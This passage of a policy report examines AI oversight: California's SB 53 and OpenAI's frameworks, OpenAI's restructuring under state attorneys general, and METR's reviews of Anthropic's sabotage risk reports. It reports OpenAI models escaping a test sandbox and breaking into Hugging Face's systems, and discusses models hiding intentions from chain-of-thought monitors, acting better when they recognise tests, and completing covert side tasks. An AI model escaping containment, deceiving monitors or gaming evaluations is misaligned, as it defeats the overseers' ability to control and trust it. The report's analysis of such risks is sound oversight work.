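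The ban on misleading statements would still have applied, because it covers anything a frontier developer says about managing catastrophic risk. The system card's introduction says the High rating activated "the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there might assume that these included protection against misalignment. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the gap later in the same document and sincerely believed its own reading. The good-faith exemption might protect it if that belief was also reasonable, but the exemption covers only statements. A company that breaks its legal framework through an honest misreading has still broken the law, although the court could consider the mistake when setting the fine.

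### Whether anyone acted

The office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta was building an AI accountability programme. The investigation in that article concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, not OpenAI's framework. As of early December 2026, Bonta appears to have taken no public action on the February complaint.

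State officials moved faster after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served his own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

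In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. That legal concept is much older than SB 53 and does not depend on it.

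The lawsuit's resemblance to The Midas Project's February warning about missing safeguards is weak evidence that the complaint influenced Bonta. He had ample reason to sue after the break-in, and CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) links the case to that event.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

The break-in gave The Midas Project a stronger argument. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said the models involved "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. These models were newer, so their behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability. But they had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to require the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading.

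Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached Critical, the level at which, under the framework, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because one of the alternative tests for that level requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

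SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports only for incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. A model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone would probably not trigger a report either.

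The statute is a little less clear than KQED suggests, because one of its categories does not require anyone to have been harmed. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests covers only tests designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and it had not asked them to escape. A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

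OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway, and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The public might have learned little even from a mandatory report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, Wiener negotiated this law with him and softened it to overcome industry opposition. Calvin told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. No one can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, but it would at least have given an outsider a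 reason to look.

### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

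OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025. In a letter to Newsom that year, it warned that heavy compliance costs would hurt small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, now makes much the same argument about OpenAI's own proposal. He says the cost of extra staff, technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. His criticism is more credible because his company specialises in systems for controlling AI and might gain from a monitoring requirement. He also accepts that more powerful models may need these protections.

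If California kept SB 53's revenue threshold for the new duties, the proposal would mainly affect OpenAI's large rivals, which may be part of its appeal. OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors.

OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation, and supporting regulation was a fairly easy way to start. Still, its request addresses a real weakness that the break-in exposed. Monitoring during development is also close to what The Midas Project wanted in February, when OpenAI monitored its internal models only after the fact.

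### Whether companies will promise less

SB 53 gives a watchdog's accusation more weight. Since the law took effect in 2026, The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law rather than only a promise, which helped turn a disputed line in a technical policy into national news. OpenAI also takes some risk when it responds publicly, because a misleading claim that it follows its framework could be a separate violation.

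The threat is limited, though. Gallagher, writing from The Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that a $1 million fine means little to OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion, or to Anthropic, whose annual revenue was approaching $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The legal fees, lost management time and embarrassing disclosures from a lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine, but only the attorney general can sue.

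The Midas Project's best source of help may be an OpenAI employee. Safety staff could see what the watchdog could not, including how widely OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex internally and what its Safety Advisory Group had decided. SB 53 protects them if they take evidence of a violation to the attorney general. The public may never learn about such a report, since the law keeps these reports confidential too.

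A legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises or word them loosely. OpenAI's two frameworks differ in this way.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can automate whole cyberattacks | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Tailors safeguards to the model "as appropriate" |
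| A model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | Halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "will work with" them if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and this is feasible | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

The two documents describe the dangerous abilities in almost the same words, but the legal one commits OpenAI to less. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also divided its policies between a legal document and a voluntary one. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

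A company can have innocent reasons for having two documents. OpenAI says its legal framework meets baseline requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework reflects practices that change and sometimes go beyond the law. Companies were also weakening their promises before SB 53 existed, mainly because of competition. But both companies put their firmest commitments in the document that the state is less able to enforce, as one would expect if they were trying to limit their legal risk.

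Precise promises carry the most legal risk because outsiders can easily tell when a company breaks them. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A company that made such a promise today in the framework SB 53 requires would risk a fine, so its lawyers would have good reason to remove the numerical limit.

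A company that keeps a strict rule may be tempted to conclude that its model falls just outside the rule. Holden Karnofsky, explaining why Anthropic gave up its earlier pause rule, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. OpenAI concluded without a robust test that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked one such capability, long-range autonomy.

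Strict rules can still affect what a company does. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Critics had been asking about that threshold for weeks, but the Hugging Face break-in alone was probably enough reason for OpenAI to act.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but she doesn't think companies should write their own. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She argues that outside audits alone would not solve the problem, because Anthropic's compliance framework demands so little that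 the company would probably pass an audit against it.

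## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general had power over OpenAI long before SB 53, because they supervise charities and OpenAI began as one. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. Critics took their objections to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials, Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, could challenge the plan in court.

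### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024).

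By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The nonprofit would receive everything above the caps. For example, an investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 20 times that sum could collect at most $200 million.

Altman described other safeguards to Congress in May 2023. He said that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its mission, that most of them held no equity in OpenAI, and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of its principles, also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

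The December 2024 plan would have turned OpenAI's for-profit into a public benefit corporation (Anthropic's legal form) with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and run charitable programmes in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors providing that much wanted conventional equity.

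A speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare points out that attorneys general cannot sue the directors of such a corporation for neglecting its public mission. Only shareholders can, and they have little reason to sue directors for favouring them. Under the plan, the public would therefore have lost the attorneys general as its main enforcers, as well as the nonprofit's control.

### How the pressure built

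Musk, who by then ran the rival developer xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the restructuring emerged and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. The Markup (2025) reported in January that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted Bonta to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay to be free of the nonprofit. Weissman had put the figure at $30 billion or more. The next month Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid OpenAI dismissed as a sham.

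On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer them to independent charities. Two days later, former employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit, in which they called the nonprofit-led structure a "fundamental safeguard". Bonta's office refused Musk permission to sue on the state's behalf.

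The most detailed case against the plan came in an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI staff. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The coalition replied a week later that this "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI needed to give more detail (Not For Private Gain). In June, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project published "The OpenAI Files", a dossier covering directors' conflicts of interest, among other things. OpenAI had already conceded on control, so the dossier could only have influenced the later terms.

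### The charitable-trust argument

The critics argued that OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets in charitable trust, meaning it had to use them for a stated public purpose. Its articles of incorporation dedicate it to making AGI benefit humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person". Its directors could not replace that purpose with another good cause, such as funding schools.

The coalition then argued that the nonprofit would never have a better way to fulfill its purpose than controlling a leading AI company. Even a fair price would not make up for losing that control, it said, because money can no longer buy that much influence over how AGI develops. In its letter, the coalition compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

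Musk's argument depended on his donations, which he said had created a trust he could enforce. The coalition relied instead on OpenAI's stated purpose and on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision about the duties of people who run a charity with a limited purpose. The coalition's argument therefore did not depend on whether anyone had made promises to Musk.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition on 15 May. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says it is "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. This denial was correct by then, but when the petitioners wrote, OpenAI's published plan still gave control to the new corporation.

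The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial stake in the business, and that exchanging this stake for shares would not divert those assets to private use. This answers a complaint about the price. But the coalition objected mainly to who would make the decisions, and owning shares, even fairly valued ones, does not give the owner the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

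OpenAI's practical argument was better. Many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, while Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta up to $65 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI, and a nonprofit in control of a failing lab would protect nobody. But the coalition had already pointed out that simplifying OpenAI's shares did not obviously require ending nonprofit control. OpenAI soon proved this by completing the restructuring with the nonprofit still in control.

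### What the attorneys general obtained

In late October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. The table also draws on OpenAI's announcements and corporate charter.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
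| Control | The corporation runs the business; the nonprofit is a shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them | As in May, but shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote |
| Profit cap | Ordinary shares; no mention of the cap | No cap | No cap; the nonprofit gets 26% of the equity and a right to more shares |
| Safety committee | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model |
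| Continuing oversight | Attorneys general lose nearly all power over the business | OpenAI promises further talks with them | Regular meetings, 21 days' notice of certain major changes, annual public reports and a named court for disputes |

The corporation's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition regretted that the rule did not clearly extend to other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

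Losing the caps could cost the nonprofit a great deal, but only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so this example assumes they limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If the business paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rules, while its 26% stake would give it $312 billion. If the business paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion under the old rules and would get $780 billion under the new ones. The nonprofit does worse under the new rules once payouts exceed about 1.35 times the total of the caps, leaving aside later dilution of its stake and the extra shares it might receive.

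The nonprofit gets those extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In October 2025 the company was valued at $500 billion and the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, so the target implies a company value of around $5 trillion. The coalition worried that this condition would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution, including when its safety committee reviews a model.

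### Who can take credit

The clearest case is the nonprofit's continued control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an interest in claiming success, but OpenAI gave a similar account. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), Taylor wrote for the company's board that it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices. This account gives critics some of the credit, although Taylor did not say which critics or arguments had mattered.

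OpenAI may also have had a business reason. The coalition's statement cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

The attorneys general required the rule about safety decisions, the notice period and the regular meetings as conditions of their consent. The safety committee already existed, with powers the nonprofit's board had defined in September 2024. The attorneys general made sure that it stayed with the nonprofit and that OpenAI could not quietly weaken it.

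Some of the conditions, including a majority of independent directors and a renewed commitment to the Charter, match requests in the April letter. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The critics may well have prompted these conditions, but Altman had already advertised several of the same safeguards in his testimony, and neither Bonta's memorandum nor Jennings's announcement mentions the letter.

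No single party can be credited with the size of the nonprofit's stake. In January 2025 the press reported a figure of about $30 billion for the stake, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation. Even 19% would have been worth only about $95 billion by October, so the rise in OpenAI's value does not fully explain the nonprofit's gain. Musk's bid, complaints about the price, Jennings's financial advisers and bargaining among investors could all have contributed.

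### How much control the nonprofit has

Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but reinstated him after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. The episode suggests that a board with full legal control may be unable to use it when the company's staff are opposed.

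The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that, under the new structure, the nonprofit and the corporation share all but one of their board members. If the corporation's directors neglected the mission, most of the people responsible for removing them would be those same directors. The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy for such a direct conflict.

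Shareholders' power to remove directors is less of a threat for now. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote together to reach the required two-thirds. They also cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. Removing directors would become easier if OpenAI issued more shares and the nonprofit's 26% stake shrank.

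Bonta's memorandum entitles him to notice of certain changes, including a sale of control, but he would have to persuade a court to block one. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a proposed change, which makes it harder for a company with far more money to overwhelm his office.

### The subpoenas to critics

While the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits disclosed that they had received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a 2025 report by Hayden Field in The Verge. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō. The Midas Project received one too, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others (The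 Decoder).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He said it was standard procedure to have a sheriff deliver the papers. Ann O'Leary, one of the lawyers who signed the May letter to Bonta, said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to another article in The Decoder.

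Johnston replied that The Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that it would have said so if OpenAI had asked. He added that the group had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's xAI. According to Futurism, insurance brokers later refused to cover the group, which Johnston blamed on news coverage of the subpoena. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said his organisation had three full-time staff and called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life".

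A large company can treat a dispute over documents as a routine legal cost, but a group with three employees has to find a lawyer, search its files and put other work aside, even if it hands over very little. Losing insurance could be worse, because a watchdog that publishes accusations against wealthy companies needs protection against lawsuits. OpenAI may not have intended these effects, but other small groups would have noticed them.

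The question about funders is fair. Musk was suing OpenAI while building a competitor, and a delay to its restructuring could have helped him. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and a donor in that position could gain if a group they funded held OpenAI back. Donors would not need to give any instructions for this to happen, since a group might find it easier to raise money for campaigns against one company than against another.

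Funding is a better guide to why a group chose its target than to whether its criticism is correct. The coalition's letter relied heavily on OpenAI's own public articles, announcements and testimony. Two state officials with their own advisers then insisted on several of the protections the coalition had asked for. There appears to be no public evidence that a competitor paid for the letter or for The Midas Project's work.

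A list of major donors and their holdings in AI companies would have answered most of O'Leary's question, and watchdogs that demand openness from others should publish one. A group's correspondence with reporters and legislators would reveal much more about its sources and plans than about its funders. Kwon's stated reason therefore justifies only part of what OpenAI demanded.

### Musk's defeat and the first year of the settlement

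Musk continued his lawsuit after the settlement. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). At the trial in spring 2026, Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions and that there was therefore no charitable trust for him to enforce.

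The jury did not decide who was right about that, because it found on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge then dismissed his claims (Fortune (2026)). According to Daily Journal, the two sides dated the alleged breach differently. Musk said it was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The status of the appeal is unclear.

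The verdict did not affect the settlement, which depends on the attorneys general's authority over charities, not on anything OpenAI owed Musk. Under the settlement, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's chair, did not also sit on the corporation's board. That deadline passed on 28 October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it.

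State officials have since investigated OpenAI for other reasons. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed the company about the safety of ChatGPT's users as it prepared to go public, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether Bonta's November lawsuit, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, also relies on the 2025 settlement.

The safety committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. But the committee also oversees safety during development, and could have demanded stronger protections before the test began. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it should have stepped in, because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority.

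## METR's reviews inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has read confidential risk reports, questioned company staff and tested models that the public could not use. AI companies invited it to do this work and can end its access. METR has no legal power over any AI company, whereas state attorneys general can legally demand documents from OpenAI.

### What METR accepts and what it refuses

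METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team that former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes set up inside the Alignment Research Center. It became a separate nonprofit under its current name in December 2023. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, mentions support from The Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, in 2024, and about $71 million in donations promised in the six months to August 2026.

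METR takes no money from AI companies or their staff, but it does accept model access and free usage, which support its research and engineering as well as its assessments. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its need for access is hard to reduce, because without access it cannot assess an unreleased model.

Much of METR's work with companies has been testing models shortly before release. It still does this for some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But in January 2025 it argued that such tests are not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it. Later that year METR began reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about risk, which also cover internal use.

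### The first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) was the company's first argument of this kind. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Its main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

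According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of its test data. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted confirmed, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

METR's most productive question was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Staff and monitoring software can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out rather than to behave well. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its report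 and later published information about the problem alongside a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is unusually good evidence that an outside review changed something, because METR asked a specific question and Anthropic corrected that point. It is also a little worrying that Anthropic seems not to have known the answer until an outsider asked.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its text. METR's main remaining objection was that a model might pursue bad aims without stating them, so innocent-looking reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage and earlier models had given little reason for concern.

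METR had to take much of what Anthropic told it on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to find out whether the company had misrepresented anything. Anthropic agreed, but METR had completed only one interview by publication. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

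### Stronger model, weaker argument

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, and raised two major objections to Anthropic's reasoning.

METR doubted Anthropic's tests of how Opus 4.6 behaves, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, mainly a small survey of employees.

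METR changed some of its judgments because of what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. After seeing more results from the scan, METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but staff had looked over those by hand. Anthropic also admitted making mistakes in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

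Anthropic was revising the report while METR worked, so METR reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the earlier version first. That is sensible, because readers who saw only the later review could not tell what METR had caught.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic relied on a staff survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report. In one section, the company argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show its limits, so the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed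 the model met this threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer on offer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

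The question itself was a bigger problem than the miscount, because its lowest answer covered everything from no chance to almost even odds. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have received the same answers as if they had all put it at one in a thousand, and only the lower estimate would support a claim of very low risk.

METR also thought the survey nudged people towards reassuring answers. Employees read in its opening line that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the crucial question was under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had mistakenly given too low an answer got no similar chance to reconsider. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five,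 but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If 18% of Anthropic's employees had disagreed, even a random sample of staff that gave 15 clear answers would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. A larger sample would have reduced that risk, but METR had a more basic doubt about whether employees can judge such things. Its own controlled trials with programmers had made it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their work.

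Anthropic's argument also had a gap that even a perfect survey would not have closed. The company reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could carry out every experiment while people still chose the research direction, and that this alone might speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct the report by admitting the missing answer and describing the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR published both on 8 May and recommended the original (METR (2026)). It promised a further review if Anthropic's revised text differed in ways that mattered. METR has listed no such review since, which weakly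 suggests Anthropic made the corrections.

The corrections were small. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the risk report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. Evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, and it would never exist for a model that a company kept for internal use. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

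### Measuring the speed of research

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a new threshold for automated AI research and changes to the rules for redaction and outside review.

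This time Anthropic addressed partial automation, saying publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. That fits METR's advice in May to consider acceleration short of full automation, but Anthropic might have done so without that advice, since its own leaders were becoming alarmed about the same thing.

METR had far more information when reviewing the R&D section than the misalignment section. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of the misalignment section solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They made small changes after feedback from the company but did not alter their conclusions. For the R&D section, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to Anthropic's researchers, between 12 August and 29 October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,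 2026). It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the Risk Report than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR was right, because the public wording, though defensible, didn't show how close the estimate was to two. Only someone with the private version could have pointed this out.

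In its own assessment, published on 5 November, METR tried to measure the acceleration. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. An index combining many benchmarks gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tasks were.

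METR again considered staff opinion and gave it little weight. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This could be true even if the models are improving only twice as fast as they would without AI. Suppose 55% of the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 45% goes on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for training runs. A project that used to take 100 days would then take about 50.

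Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR reports that the company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic's reason is plausible for a company that fears an AI race, but it would also want to protect the same details for commercial reasons. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

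METR published a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, but few others repeated its caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect AI that improves itself (RSI) sooner. Outsiders have little chance of noticing if METR has misread the evidence it could not discuss. Cotra had argued in September, before METR published, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments they cannot inspect.

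### Four companies in one report

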